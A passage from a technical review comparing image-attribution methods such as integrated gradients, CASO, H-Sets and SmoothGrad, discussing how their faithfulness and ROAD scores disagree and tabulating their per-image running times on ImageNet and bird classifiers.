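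The same measure can rank methods differently depending on how the test is run. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the insertion and deletion tests with the procedure from the original MDA paper, which uses 5,000 high-confidence images, a blurred fill for insertion and a black fill for deletion. MDA then scored 0.624 and TIS 0.565, reversing their order in the table.

The largest disagreement is between the ROAD scores and the faithfulness correlations in Mehrotra's paper. Integrated gradients did well on the birds by ROAD, but its average faithfulness correlation was slightly negative in all eight settings, between −0.017 and −0.004. Most other averages were also close to zero, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.4.

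H-Sets did better in a few settings, scoring 0.25 on ImageNet with ResNet101 and about 0.12 on three of the bird networks. But Archipelago scored higher than H-Sets on ImageNet with DenseNet121, and both Archipelago and CAFO scored higher on the birds with the same network, so the published numbers don't support Mehrotra's conclusion that H-Sets consistently outperforms every other method on this test.

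That last setting also has the largest gap between CAFO and CASO, 0.14 against −0.02. CAFO's standard deviation there is 0.34, so the gap is weak evidence against the Hessian. For most of these maps, the test can't distinguish a good explanation from a useless one, so its results neither confirm nor contradict the ROAD scores.

### Running times

The differences in cost are much larger and clearer than the differences in score. These are Mehrotra's average times per ImageNet image, in seconds:

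| Network | CAFO | Integrated gradients | CASO | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.4 | 24 |
| ResNet101 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 16 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 17 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 16 | 46 |

CASO takes 13 to 123 times as long as CAFO and gets the same ROAD score. On average across the four networks, explaining 1,000 images would take about two minutes with CAFO, three minutes with integrated gradients, 1.7 hours with CASO and seven hours with H-Sets.

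CASO was 12 to 177 times slower than integrated gradients on ImageNet, although a single CASO search should take about as much computation as a modest run of integrated gradients. One likely reason is that the steps of the CASO search can't run in parallel, whereas those of integrated gradients can. The program may also repeat the search to find a suitable sparsity penalty. Mehrotra used the code that accompanied the 2019 paper, so a newer implementation could probably reduce the gap.

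SmoothGrad falls between these extremes. On a vision transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.02 seconds for a plain gradient and 1.12 seconds for SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies. Schinagl and colleagues measured 0.25 seconds for integrated gradients on the same design, but on a different graphics card, so these times don't establish that integrated gradients is faster than SmoothGrad.

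AHA takes only 0.016 seconds per image, but it first needs about 4.5 hours of training on four graphics cards for each classifier. Based on the reported figures, it saves time overall after about 1,200 images compared with MDA, 14,000 compared with TIS, and 69,000 compared with integrated gradients. The training is therefore hard to justify over integrated gradients on speed alone unless someone has a very large collection to explain.

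Users of H-Sets can save time by computing fewer sets. On the bird images with VGG16, one set took 15.8 seconds and scored 0.66, while the default of five took 25.0 seconds and scored 0.65. With the default, H-Sets scores 0.02 to 0.05 higher than integrated gradients on the bird classifiers and takes 115 to 231 times as long.
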